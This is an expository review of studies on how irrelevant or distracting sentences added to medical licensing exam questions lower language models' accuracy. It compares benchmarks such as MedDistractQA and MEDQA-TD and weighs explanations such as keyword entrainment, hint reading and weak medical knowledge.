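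For each of 16 proprietary and open models, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, sampled 100 questions that the model had already answered correctly and altered them in six ways. In one of these, which they call narrative distraction, GPT-4o inserted a plausible but irrelevant remark, such as an unrelated diagnosis in a relative or a pet. The models then got 19% of the questions wrong on average, the lowest failure rate of the six changes.

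The 19% is a share of the questions the models first answered correctly, so it isn't comparable with a drop in percentage points. At the models' median clean accuracy of 86%, it would be a loss of about 16 points, not counting answers that changed from wrong to right.

The drop in accuracy that Pan and colleagues found looks much larger than the 3.8 points that proprietary models lost on MedDistractQA, but another change to the questions may account for part of it. Pan and colleagues also told the models that more than one option could be correct, although MedQA questions have a single answer. That instruction alone lowered the median score from 86% to 80%.

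The instruction also makes some errors debatable. In one example, which Pan and colleagues gave to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, a boy with asthma may receive an experimental drug against a substance that makes antibodies switch class. The added sentence mentions that his cousin's favourite number is 13, and IL-13 is one of the options marked wrong. The usual exam answer is IL-4, but IL-13 can also promote the switch to the type of antibody involved in allergies, so there is a medical reason to choose both when several options are allowed. Pan and colleagues would count that answer as a failure.

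### General ability

The simplest explanation for the differences between models is that better models are harder to mislead. On MedDistractQA, clean accuracy accounted for 58% of the variation (r²) in accuracy drops with nonliteral sentences and 49% with bystander sentences. On the neurosurgery questions, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and the size of the drop was −0.66, where −1 would mean that a model with higher clean accuracy always had a smaller drop.

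These correlations may largely reflect the difference between proprietary and open models. In the neurosurgery results, the proprietary models cluster at high accuracy and small drops, and the general open models cluster at low accuracy and large drops. Two such clusters would produce a strong correlation even if ability made no difference within either cluster. Developers disclose little about how they train proprietary models, so something other than medical ability could explain why these models are harder to distract. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not establish the cause.

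The open models in the table can be compared without that contrast. Across the nine rows, clean accuracy accounts for about 45% of the variation in MedDistractQA drops, close to the original result. On MEDQA-TD it accounts for only about 25%, which could easily be chance with so few models. Granite, which had the lowest clean accuracy at 51.5%, lost 22.4 points, while Qwen3-8B in thinking mode started 26 points higher and lost 20.5.

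The way Hong and colleagues chose sentences for MEDQA-TD probably explains some of this. Strong models may do better on MedDistractQA mainly because they ignore the less distracting sentences, and the selection left few of those in MEDQA-TD.

Measuring the drop in percentage points also understates the strong models' advantage. In the four rows with the highest clean accuracy, models lost 26 to 29% of their right answers on MEDQA-TD, compared with 34 to 47% in the other five. General ability seems to help, but even the best of these open models lost about a quarter of its right answers.

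Model size predicts the drop in accuracy less well than initial accuracy does. Vishwanath and colleagues list the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, o3 and Claude among the models that were harder to mislead. But among the smaller models in the table, MedGemma (27 billion parameters) lost slightly more accuracy on MEDQA-TD than HuatuoGPT-o1 (8 billion), and Falcon3 (10 billion) lost more than either.

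### Medical training

Across all the models tested on MedDistractQA, the drop in accuracy did not differ significantly between general models and those further trained on medical text (p = 0.68 with nonliteral sentences and 0.55 with bystander sentences).

Meerkat and UltraMedical are medical models that both began as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Meerkat lost significantly less accuracy than the original model, with p-values of 0.04 for nonliteral sentences and 0.002 for bystander sentences. UltraMedical seemed to lose more than the original, but the difference was not significant. Since only Meerkat showed a benefit, medical training in general cannot explain it. The details of the training may matter. Meerkat's developers, for example, used medical textbooks to teach it to reason.

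The evidence for Meerkat is also stronger for one type of sentence than for the other. A p-value of 0.04 means little in a paper that reports more than a dozen such tests. Hong and colleagues tested Meerkat too, by its letter scores, and their results fit this reading:

| Drop in points | Meerkat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MedDistractQA, nonliteral | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| MedDistractQA, bystander | 7.2 | 10.1 |
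| MEDQA-TD, nonliteral | 25.5 | 23.0 |
| MEDQA-TD, bystander | 25.0 | 24.6 |

Meerkat has an advantage only with MedDistractQA's bystander sentences, not with the more damaging ones in MEDQA-TD. Its clean accuracy was 63.0%, three points above Llama-3-8B-Instruct's, so the training improved its exam score without making it generally harder to distract. When Meerkat reasoned in writing, its clean accuracy rose to 72.7%, but it still lost about 24 points on MEDQA-TD.

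The other two medical models can be compared with general models of similar accuracy on clean questions. On those questions, MedGemma, which Google adapted from its general Gemma models, scored 73.3%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 70.9%. MedGemma's accuracy fell slightly more than Phi-4's on both tests. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model that reasons before it answers, scored 74.6% on clean questions, against 77.5% for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. It lost 1.6 points more than Qwen3-8B on MedDistractQA and 1.0 point less on MEDQA-TD. None of these differences suggests that medical training protects a model from irrelevant words beyond what it adds to clean accuracy.

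In the neurosurgery study, the three medical models scored significantly lower than the proprietary models with and without the added sentences, but their drops in accuracy did not differ significantly. The study's summary nonetheless describes both medical and general open models as losing more accuracy than proprietary ones, which the statistical test does not support for the medical models.

### Reasoning

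On MedDistractQA, the most robust models were proprietary ones built for reasoning, such as o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model in that test wrote out a chain of thought, so written reasoning alone can't explain their advantage. They were also among the most capable models available in early 2025, so the comparison can't show whether the advantage came from training that rewards careful reasoning or from general ability.

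Vishwanath and colleagues also examined open models that had learned to reason by distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on reasoning written by a larger one. These models had lower clean accuracy than their counterparts without such training, and bystander sentences reduced their accuracy more (p = 0.003). The difference in the drop from nonliteral sentences fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Learning to imitate another model's reasoning evidently does not guarantee that a model can ignore irrelevant details. But here too, the lower clean accuracy complicates the comparison, because weaker models tend to have larger drops anyway.

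Qwen3-8B allows a better comparison because the same model can answer with its thinking mode on or off. With thinking off and letter scores, its accuracy fell by 13.1 points on MedDistractQA and 29.7 on MEDQA-TD. With thinking on, it fell by only 7.5 and 20.5 points, even though the model had more correct answers to lose, with clean accuracy of 77.5% rather than 63.4%.

An ordinary chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, helped much less than thinking mode. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still lost about 12 points on MedDistractQA and 26 on MEDQA-TD when it reasoned this way. On MEDQA-TD, the ordinary chain of thought reduced the drop by less than four points, compared with about nine for thinking mode.

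The added sentences still lowered accuracy a lot in thinking mode. With the sentences from MEDQA-TD, Qwen3-8B scored 57.0% in this mode, below the 63.4% it scored on clean questions without reasoning.

Extended reasoning made Qwen3-8B less likely to answer wrongly, but it hardly changed the share of wrong answers that were the target option, the one the sentence suggested. In thinking mode, that share was about 83% with nonliteral sentences and 84% with bystander sentences. With thinking off, it was 83% and 86%. On the clean questions, the same options made up a little under half of the model's wrong answers in thinking mode.

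### Newer proprietary models

The proprietary models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. The leading proprietary models of 2026 appear to have no published scores on MedDistractQA, the neurosurgery questions or MEDQA-TD. Hong and colleagues tested only open models because their method for removing the effect of a sentence requires access to a model's internal calculations.

The average drops of 3.8 and 3.7 points cannot be assumed to apply to current proprietary models. The correlation with clean accuracy suggests that better models would lose less on MedDistractQA, but it comes from 29 older models, so it is weak evidence about models with near-maximum exam scores. Developers may also have changed much else since.

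Proprietary models' losses on MEDQA-TD are even harder to estimate, since none has a published score there. If their losses grew in the same proportion as those of the open models, an average drop of 3.8 points on MedDistractQA would become about 7 to 11 points on MEDQA-TD. This is only a rough guess, because open models with similar drops on MedDistractQA can have quite different drops on MEDQA-TD. Granite and Falcon3 both lost 12.1 points on MedDistractQA, but on MEDQA-TD Granite lost 22.4 and Falcon3 lost 27.0.

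## Which features of the added sentence do the damage

An added sentence makes the question longer and introduces details irrelevant to the diagnosis. In MedDistractQA and MEDQA-TD, it also suggests a particular wrong option. Any of these changes could lower a model's accuracy, so researchers have to compare sentences that have only some of these features.

### Everyday details and extra length

In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2025) tested irrelevant sentences without medical content. They took 512 MedQA cases that call for a diagnosis and removed the answer options, so the models had to name the disease. For each case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote ten red herring sentences about the patient's hobbies, background or daily life, which the team inserted at random breaks between the original sentences.

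One case describes a 61-year-old man with failing kidneys and mottled, purplish feet two weeks after a heart procedure. The added sentences mention his new fishing boat, his work as an accountant and the granite countertops in his renovated kitchen. A clinician with more than ten years' experience reviewed 51 of the 512 cases and judged that none of their added sentences could affect the diagnosis.

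Nine open-weight models answered every case three times, writing out their reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether each diagnosis was correct. All nine lost accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost the most, 9.4 points, followed by the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma with about 6.5 and the older Mixtral 8x7B with 5.6. Llama 4 Scout and two Qwen3 models lost between 3 and 5 points. GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and the larger MedGemma lost 1.5 to 2.4 points, which could be due to chance.

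The reported p-values may overstate the evidence for the drops of 3 to 5 points. They are consistent with treating three runs of the same case as three separate cases, which exaggerates the amount of data. However, the test also ignores the pairing between clean and altered cases, which makes real differences harder to detect.

Cai and colleagues varied the added text for two of the models to find out what caused the drop in accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the change from the clean cases in brackets.

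| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.87 | 40.49 |
| One sentence | 35.42 (−3.45) | 38.80 (−1.69) |
| Five sentences, scattered | 29.23 (−9.64) | 35.68 (−4.81) |
| Ten sentences, scattered | 29.49 (−9.38) | 34.90 (−5.59) |
| Ten sentences in one block | 32.94 (−5.93) | 36.91 (−3.58) |
| Blank space replacing the ten sentences | 38.97 (+0.10) | 39.91 (−0.58) |

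Blank space with as many characters as the ten sentences had almost no effect, so Cai and colleagues attribute the losses to the meaning of the sentences, not to the added length. The comparison is slightly unfair because a long run of spaces can take up far fewer tokens (the chunks of text a language model processes) than a sentence of the same length. But doubling the number of sentences from five to ten did no further harm to Llama and little to Mixtral, which also counts against length as the main cause.

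The effect of a single everyday sentence is harder to interpret, because some of it could reflect a general sensitivity to changes in the text. Adding one lowered Llama's accuracy by 3.45 points, but accuracy fell nearly as much when Cai and colleagues changed the wording without adding irrelevant details. The drop was 3.4 points when they had the cases rewritten in an informal style and 3.0 points when they replaced common terms with medical abbreviations.

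An everyday sentence can also acquire a medical meaning, and it is hard to write one about someone's life that has no possible medical association. In the case of the man with failing kidneys, Llama cited the silica in granite and diagnosed scleroderma renal crisis, a kidney emergency caused by an autoimmune disease. Llama's mistake began with a correct fact, since inhaled silica dust is a risk factor for scleroderma. GPT-OSS-120B dismissed the countertops as irrelevant and concluded that cholesterol crystals released during the heart procedure had blocked small blood vessels, which fits the findings much better.

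### Small talk in licensing exam questions

The small-talk test by Safrai and colleagues also kept medical terms out of the added text. Thirty-five people recruited online wrote sentences about their past few days, as if talking to a friend. One described a bike ride to a park to watch the birds. The researchers removed short sentences and changed the rest to the third person, which left 143. They inserted one of these after every sentence of 122 questions from USMLE Step 3.

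ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 answered each question both with its answer options and as an open question. A physician on the team marked the answers. When the small talk was added, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy on open questions fell from 61.5% to 44.3%, or 21 fewer correct answers. With options, its accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.9%, or four fewer correct answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). ChatGPT-4 scored 67.2% on open questions and 83.6% with options, with or without the small talk.

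These models are from 2023, and OpenAI has replaced them several times, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The test is also small, with only 122 questions. On MedDistractQA, proprietary models lost an average of 3.8 points with nonliteral sentences. If ChatGPT-4's true loss were the same size, it would amount to only about five questions on this test.

ChatGPT-3.5 may have done better with options because none of them related to a bike ride or a similar remark. When there are no options, an irrelevant detail can lead a model to any diagnosis, as the granite did with Llama. The losses that Cai and colleagues found on open questions might therefore have been smaller if the models had been given a list of options.

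Safrai and colleagues warned that real small talk with a doctor may sound more medical than the sentences they tested and might mislead even ChatGPT-4. In a follow-up survey, they asked ten people what they would say to their doctor. The replies were closer in meaning to the exam questions than the tested sentences were (0.65 against 0.60 on an automatic measure of similarity), but the researchers did not test whether the replies also misled models more.

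### Medical words that suggest a wrong option

A simple comparison suggests that medical words add little to the harm. Hong and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reasoned in writing, a distracting sentence from MedDistractQA lowered its accuracy from 67.7% to 61.6% on average. This is a net loss of 9% of its right answers. The model also lost 9% of its right answers when Cai and colleagues added a single everyday sentence.

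However, the two tests used different cases and formats. Cai and colleagues gave the model no answer options, which may have made it easier to mislead with everyday details. Their estimate for a single sentence is also imprecise, because a difference of 3.45 points on 512 cases is close to what chance could produce. So the similar percentages don't show that medical words are harmless.

MEDQA-TD allows better comparisons because the questions and format stay the same. Llama's gain when the added sentence pointed to the correct option also holds on average across four models, which scored 78.5% with helpful sentences, about 65% on clean questions and 40.8% with misleading sentences. General confusion caused by medical words can't explain the gain with helpful sentences.

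Hong and colleagues also added sentences that had medical wording but shared no important word with the answer options. These were jokes and bystander remarks written for other MEDQA-TD questions. Hong and colleagues inserted up to three of them into each question, before its own distracting sentence, and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B with thinking off, and Meerkat.

Accuracy rose by 3.6 to 6.9 points, rather than falling further, when a question contained three extra sentences. The share of answers that picked the target option fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points. The extra sentences apparently weakened the influence of the original distracting sentence, so more irrelevant text does not always cause more errors.

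Hong and colleagues then took questions with one extra sentence, blocked the model from using one sentence at a time, and checked whether its answer changed. Blocking the extra sentence changed the answer in 10 to 14% of questions, only slightly more than the 8 to 10% for an ordinary sentence from the vignette. Blocking the question's own distracting sentence changed it in 31 to 42%.

This is the best available evidence that a match with a wrong option matters more than medical wording alone, but the comparison is imperfect. Hong and colleagues had selected each question's own distracting sentence for the harm it did there, whereas the extra sentences were not selected this way for their new questions. The selected sentence also came last, which is the most damaging position. An extra sentence could also share a concept with an option without sharing a word, as the remark about candy and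 low blood sugar did with "hypoglycemia".

### Wording and the model's prior uncertainty

Two sentences that suggest the same wrong option can do very different amounts of harm. In one MEDQA-TD question, the correct option is smudge cells, the burst white blood cells often seen in a type of leukemia. The added sentence is about an aunt's parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct switched its answer to teardrop cells. Some of the other candidate sentences suggesting teardrop cells would probably have been easier to ignore.

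In the comparison with random candidates, the choice of wording reduced Llama's and Qwen3-8B's accuracy about as much as the choice of target did. Both effects appeared with both sentence types, and every 95% interval excluded zero.

Part of a distracting sentence's effect doesn't depend on the patient. Hong and colleagues removed the vignette and gave the models only the final question and the options, with or without the distracting sentence. The selected sentences still raised the score of the target option relative to the correct one. Those that raised it more also did more damage when the vignette was present. In the parrot example, the word "teardrop" alone could favour the option "teardrop cells", whatever the patient's symptoms.

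The model's confidence in its original answer also matters. Hong and colleagues took the questions that each model answered correctly without the added sentence and divided them into four equal groups by the gap between the model's scores for the correct option and the target. In the group with the smallest gaps, where the model was least confident, 57 to 78% of the answers flipped to the target, compared with 10 to 25% in the group with the largest gaps.

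A distracting sentence can therefore change even a fairly confident answer, although close decisions account for a large share of the flips. Prior uncertainty may also partly explain why the choice of target matters, since the most damaging target is often a wrong option that the model already found plausible. It could help explain why models with higher accuracy on the original questions tend to lose less, if they are less often uncertain between two options.

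### Position in the vignette

MEDQA-TD comes in three versions, with the same distracting sentence at the start, in the middle or at the end of the vignette. All nine models in the main comparison did worst with the sentence at the end. Depending on the model and sentence type, their accuracy was 4.1 to 10.5 points lower than with the sentence in the middle or at the start.

Moving the added sentence away from the end reduces the harm but does not remove it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost an average of 21 points with the sentence at the end and about 13 with it at the start or in the middle. In the seven rows of results based on letter scores, the start was not consistently better than the middle. But the two models that reasoned at length before answering, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and HuatuoGPT-o1, did better with the sentence at the start. In that mode, Qwen3-8B lost an average of about 20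 points with the sentence at the end, 15 in the middle and 11 at the start.

Hong and colleagues' test may exaggerate the difference, because they chose each sentence for the harm it did at the end of the vignette. Another candidate might have been more damaging at the start. The last position is also directly before the final question, so the results can't show whether a sentence does more harm there because it is late in the text or because it is next to the question.

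In the study by Cai and colleagues, ten red herring sentences lowered Llama's score by 3.45 points more when they were scattered through a case than when they were placed in one block. Position may help to explain the difference. When ten sentences are inserted at random points, at least one is likely to be near the end of the case. A single block placed at random would usually be somewhere else, but Cai and colleagues don't report where they put it. Scattering the sentences also separates the clinical findings from one another, which might itself lower the score.

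### Jokes and remarks about other people

Nonliteral sentences use medical words in a nonmedical sense, such as the zodiac sign Cancer, while bystander sentences mention someone with a real medical problem, such as an aunt's friend with low blood sugar. This difference would matter to a human reader. If models handled medical words by their meaning in context, nonliteral sentences should be much easier for them to ignore than bystander sentences.

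In the original MedDistractQA results from Vishwanath and colleagues, nonliteral and bystander sentences did almost equal harm, both to general open models and to proprietary ones. The nine rows of results from Hong and colleagues show small differences in opposite directions on the two tests. Average accuracy was 0.7 points lower with nonliteral sentences on MedDistractQA, and about 1.9 points lower with bystander sentences on MEDQA-TD.

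Individual models show larger differences between bystander and nonliteral sentences, but there is no sign that either type is generally worse. On MEDQA-TD, Qwen3-8B with thinking off scored 5.4 points lower with bystander sentences than with nonliteral ones, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 2.9 points higher. Some of this variation may come from the sentences themselves, because Hong and colleagues selected the target and wording separately for each type. The two sentences for the same question may therefore suggest different wrong options, one more tempting than the other.

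### Medical and non-medical versions of the same sentence

The effect of medical vocabulary by itself remains unclear because existing tests change vocabulary and other features together. MedDistractQA, MEDQA-TD and the narrative distraction test all build their medical sentences from wrong options. For the narrative distraction test, the writing model was told to write a casual sentence that refers to a chosen wrong option (*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, 2025). In the two tests with everyday sentences, the added sentences avoid medical terms and were not written to match any option.

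No published study appears to have tested models on the same question with a medical and a non-medical sentence that are otherwise alike. The zodiac example could be adapted for this. In a question with a type of cancer among the wrong options, the patient's sign could be Cancer in one version and Leo in another, with the sentence otherwise unchanged. A third version could use a medical word that matches no option, such as a remark that a friend's business is "hemorrhaging money" in a question unrelated to bleeding. If only the Cancer version lowered accuracy, the match with the wrong option would be the likely cause. If the business remark lowered accuracy as much, medical vocabulary would be harmful even without a match.

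## Why the model follows the irrelevant word

A distracting sentence seems to cause errors mainly by suggesting a particular wrong option. There are three plausible explanations for why a model follows the suggestion, and more than one could apply to the same answer.

The simplest explanation is that the model matches keywords. It would favour an option because the option's words, or ideas associated with them, appear in the text, almost regardless of what the text says about them. The phrase "single-stranded DNA" would lead it to the same option whether the phrase described a virus or the plot of a novel.

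The model may also treat the irrelevant word as a hint. Examiners choose the details of a vignette, so a student may reasonably suspect that an odd remark is a clue. A model trained on many exam questions could pick up the same habit. Vishwanath and colleagues published what looks like an example, GPT-4o's reply about the novel. The reply opens with a plan to analyse the boy's symptoms and "the hint provided in the question".

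The remaining explanation is weak medical knowledge. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, its answer is a guess, and even a meaningless added sentence could change it. Under this explanation, the added sentence would not change answers that the model has the knowledge to get right.

These explanations predict different results. If models match keywords, an irrelevant word should make them more likely to choose the option it matches, even when nobody could take the word for a clue. This should improve accuracy when that option is correct and reduce it otherwise. If models treat the word as a hint, accuracy should change in the same way, but the effect should shrink when the remark can't plausibly be a clue. If weak knowledge is the whole explanation, the word shouldn't change the answers that a model knows.

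### Sentences that point to the correct option

Hong and colleagues tested five models with the misleading MEDQA-TD sentences and with the helpful ones, which suggest the correct option. Neither kind is evidence about the patient, so a model that ignored both would score about the same with either.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over nonliteral and bystander sentences. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores. Some clean scores differ slightly from those given earlier because this comparison used a different method of reading the models' answers.

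| Model | Clean | Sentence suggests a wrong option | Sentence suggests the correct option | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 64.7 | 35.0 | 83.1 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.7 | 40.2 | 71.3 | 31.1 |
| Meerkat (medical) | 62.7 | 37.5 | 79.0 | 41.5 |
| Phi-4 | 70.6 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 30.0 |
| Average of these four | 64.9 | 40.8 | 78.5 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 43.0 | 20.8 | 73.5 | 52.6 |

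The four main models average 78.5% accuracy with the helpful sentence and 40.8% with the misleading one, a gap of 37.7 points, or about 480 of the 1,273 questions. The average model therefore gets at least that many questions right with the helpful sentence and wrong with the misleading one, although the patient is the same.

The models followed helpful and misleading sentences about equally, in proportion to the number of answers each could change. Helpful sentences corrected a net 39% of the wrong answers, and misleading ones made a net 37% of the right answers wrong. Accuracy rose by 13.6 points with helpful sentences and fell by 24.1 with misleading ones because the models had fewer wrong answers than right ones to begin with.

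Part of the gap comes from selecting the most damaging misleading sentences. If that selection lowered all four models' scores by 7 to 12 points, as it did for Llama and Qwen3-8B, using random sentences in both directions would still leave a large gap of roughly 26 to 31 points.

Hong and colleagues also blocked the model from using the added sentence when processing the later text. Average accuracy returned to 64.4% with the misleading sentences and 65.0% with the helpful ones, almost exactly the clean score. Both the losses and the gains therefore depend on the model using that sentence.

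A cue to the correct answer can make a model look much better at medicine than it is. OLMo-2, the weakest of the five models, answered only 43.0% of the clean questions correctly, but 73.5% when the joke or remark suggested the correct option. The second score is higher than Phi-4's on the clean questions.

A model may also answer some ordinary questions correctly by relying on the same kind of cue. A description of a patient contains words associated with the correct diagnosis, so matching those words to an answer option will often give the right answer. This is usually harmless, since sickle-shaped cells on a blood smear are evidence of sickle cell disease. However, a model that would choose the same option after reading those words in a joke is not using them as evidence about the patient. Its score on questions without irrelevant medical words doesn't show whether it is using them as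 evidence, because it gets the same mark either way.

It is hard to say how many ordinary answers this affects. Hong and colleagues found that the most influential sentence was also the one that fitted the rest of the case least well in only 12 to 13% of clean questions, slightly below the 15% expected by chance. Answers to clean questions therefore don't usually depend on stray details. They could still depend on keywords within the relevant sentences, which this measurement would not detect.

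### Words that gain by being mentioned

Language models tend to give a word a higher probability if it has already appeared in the text. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They found it in all five models they tested (GPT-2 XL and four versions of Meta's Llama).

Their test puts a short piece of text in front of a simple factual question. One question asks what colour mangoes are on the inside, and the correct answer is orange. Niu and colleagues placed different texts before it and measured how the model's scores for the possible next words changed:

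- A related fact, that bananas are white on the inside, raised the score of "white".
- An unrelated fact, that the capital of Canada is Ottawa, raised the score of "Ottawa".
- A single random word, "Promotion", raised the score of "Promotion".

The last result is the most useful for choosing between the explanations. No exam-taker would read "Promotion" as a hint about the colour of a mango, and not knowing about fruit wouldn't make a model more likely to choose that word than any other. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from repetition alone.

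Without the added text, the models typically gave these words a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The added text could multiply that by 10 to 100. Even a 100-fold increase from 1 in 1,000 gives only about 10%, so a repeated word often becomes more likely without becoming the model's answer.

The same effect could matter much more when two answers are close. Suppose a model gives the target option a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If a repeated word multiplied those odds by ten, they would become 10 to 4, or about a 71% chance. A word that starts at 1 in 100,000 would rise only to about 1 in 10,000. The effect on exam options may be smaller than tenfold, since Niu and colleagues measured it on words that were improbable to begin with, but keyword matching would still do most harm to answers that were already uncertain.

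Meaning affects the size of the increase, which was larger after false statements than after true ones. For example, "green" gained more after a claim that bananas are green on the inside than "white" did after the true statement. Related text could also help, even when it did not contain the answer. Given the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia came first, it favoured "Spanish", apparently because that sentence showed what kind of answer was needed.

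Entrainment does not fully explain errors on medical exams, partly because of the multiple-choice format. The list of options already mentions all four answers, so the distracting sentence only gives one of them an extra mention. Niu and colleagues did not test the effect of an extra mention. The model also has to answer with a letter. A mention of single-stranded DNA may make that phrase more probable, but something must then connect the phrase with the letter A.

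A chain of thought could provide that connection. If a recently mentioned disease is more likely to come up in the model's reasoning, the model may then argue for it and choose the matching answer letter. GPT-4o's reply about the novel is consistent with this, though nobody has shown that it happened there.

Strict entrainment also requires the distracting sentence to share a word with the target option, but some distracting sentences, such as the remark about candy, share only an idea with it. Keyword matching can explain the errors these sentences cause only if it includes such associations. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) study entrainment at the level of whole sentences, which is closer to what happens in an exam question.

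*Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao et al., 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on an exact match. It describes errors in which a model infers its answer from irrelevant context as class-based. The model chooses an answer from the class the question requires, but the irrelevant context affects which member of the class it chooses. In the question about the boy's infection, the class would be types of viral genetic material, and the joke would affect which type the model chose. Multiple-choice questions may be prone to this error because the options usually belong to one class and the distracting sentence suggests one of them.

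### Remarks treated as hints

GPT-4o's written reply is the clearest evidence that models read the irrelevant word as a hint, but a model's chain of thought doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer. In one reply to a MEDQA-TD question, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct called the added remark a red herring but then used it as a clue and chose the option it suggested, whereas a student who had spotted a red herring would normally ignore it.

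The results from letter scores are also hard to explain if models deliberately infer that the irrelevant word is a hint. Most models in the main comparison answered without writing out any reasoning, yet their accuracy fell sharply. Qwen3-8B also lost less accuracy with extended reasoning. If reasoning about the examiner's intentions were the main cause, more reasoning should have increased the loss.

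A model trained on thousands of exam questions may automatically give weight to every detail, because details in those questions usually matter. This habit would be difficult to distinguish from keyword matching by accuracy alone.

Changing the setting might separate the two explanations. If models follow the remark because they treat it as written by an examiner, they should follow it less when the same text appears in a clinic transcript full of small talk. The existing tests provide little evidence on this. In their standard instructions, Hong and colleagues told the model that it was an assistant for decisions in a clinical setting, and it still followed the remarks. But they then asked it to answer a multiple-choice question, so the task still resembled an exam.

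Accuracy rose when Hong and colleagues inserted up to three unrelated remarks before the distracting sentence. Hint reading could explain this, because a vignette full of odd remarks looks less like one with a planted clue. A simpler explanation is that, at each step, a model divides a fixed amount of attention (the weight it gives to earlier words) over all the text so far, so the extra sentences leave less for the distracting one.

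The measurements give this simpler explanation some support. Adding three extra sentences reduced the model's attention to the original distracting sentence, measured at the point where the model answers, by 22 to 32%. When Hong and colleagues added just one extra sentence, questions with a larger fall in attention also tended to have a larger fall in the target option's advantage over the correct one, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Those correlations are weak, so the loss of attention probably explains only a small part of the improvement.

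### Gaps in medical knowledge

Weak knowledge makes a model easier to mislead, since answers flip most often when the correct option and the target option were already close. Whether weak knowledge is enough by itself to explain the flips depends on how the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

Suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly among the four options. If it knows a share k of the answers, its clean accuracy is

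k + (1 − k) / 4

The four main models averaged 64.9%, which gives k = 53%. A distracting sentence that affected only guesses could not lower accuracy below 53%. With the distracting sentences, the models averaged 40.8%, so on these assumptions the sentences must also have made the models miss some questions they could otherwise answer. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode gives a minimum of 70%, but the model scored 57.0%.

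But models probably don't always guess blindly. A model may rule out two options and guess between the other two. If it always guessed this way, clean accuracy would be k + (1 − k) / 2, and k would be only 30%. Accuracy could then fall to 40.8% without the model losing any answer it knew. So the total scores alone can't rule out weak knowledge as the reason the models were vulnerable.

The stronger objection is that weak knowledge doesn't explain which way the model will guess. A model that is unsure between two diagnoses could move towards either one, but in these tests it usually moves towards the one the sentence suggests. Keyword matching or hint reading must explain that direction. Weak knowledge is therefore more useful for explaining which answers are vulnerable.

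It is also hard to explain the confident answers that flipped as guessing. If a single joke can reverse a clear preference, it does more than decide between answers the model rated about equally. A large lead for one answer still doesn't prove knowledge, because the model's confidence can rest on a mistaken idea or a lucky association.

Keyword matching, broadly defined to include associations, is the best supported of the three explanations. It fits the findings that helpful sentences improve answers, that irrelevant words affect answers given without written reasoning, and that a random word like "Promotion" can influence the model. Hint reading may also contribute in some replies, and gaps in the model's knowledge make the effects of keyword matching worse.

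### Other shortcuts on medical exams

Models may also get medical exam questions right by picking the most familiar option, even when no irrelevant sentence has been added. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this weakness by replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that had worked out the answer should choose the replacement, while one that picks the most familiar option would probably choose a wrong answer.

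Cocchieri and colleagues made nearly the same change in ReMedQA, using the wording "None of the provided options", and all 11 models lost accuracy. On the MedQA questions, GPT-5-mini fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 fell from 83.1% to 41.7%. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, fell from 65.7% to 4.7%.

Keyword matching could produce this result. The three wrong options still contain medical words that may match the vignette, while "None of the provided options" has no medical words to match. But the models may also have learned that such an option is rarely correct. MedGemma chose it only 4.7% of the time, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it must have been avoiding the option despite instructions to choose "none" if the others were wrong.

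The changed question is also harder. A model can answer the original by recognising one correct option, but the new version requires it to reject three wrong ones. The losses show that these models are better at recognising a correct option than at noticing that it is missing, but they don't establish that shared words caused the errors.

Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training could teach a model to assume that one of the listed answers is correct. MedGemma-4B scored 13.2 points higher on the standard MedQA questions than Gemma-3-4B, the general model it is based on, but 6.4 points lower when the correct option was missing. Such a habit would resemble hint reading, since both rely on how exams normally work.

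ReMedQA also includes a test that gives the model only the four options, without the question or the vignette, so guessing would score about 25%. On the medical parts of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 52.1% and GPT-5-mini 51.8%. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini scored 44.1%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B each scored about 39%.

The models had no vignette, so these scores can't come from keyword overlap between the vignette and an option. They point to other sources of correct answers, such as patterns among the options or memory of the test. The instructions encouraged the use of memory by stating that the model had been trained on the dataset and should recall the answer, or guess if it could not.

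Some of the correct answers also involved real medical knowledge. In one MedQA question, the options were a foot brace, two operations and reassurance. GPT-5-mini correctly inferred that the hidden question concerned a baby whose forefoot turned inward, a condition that usually corrects itself, and it chose reassurance. A doctor, however, would never have to infer the question from the options.

Other correct answers were luck. One hidden question asked how long the material alginate takes to form a gel. GPT-5-mini's reasoning went from asthma drugs to the muscle relaxant suxamethonium, which lasts three to four minutes, and it chose "3-4 mins", which happened to be the correct time for alginate.

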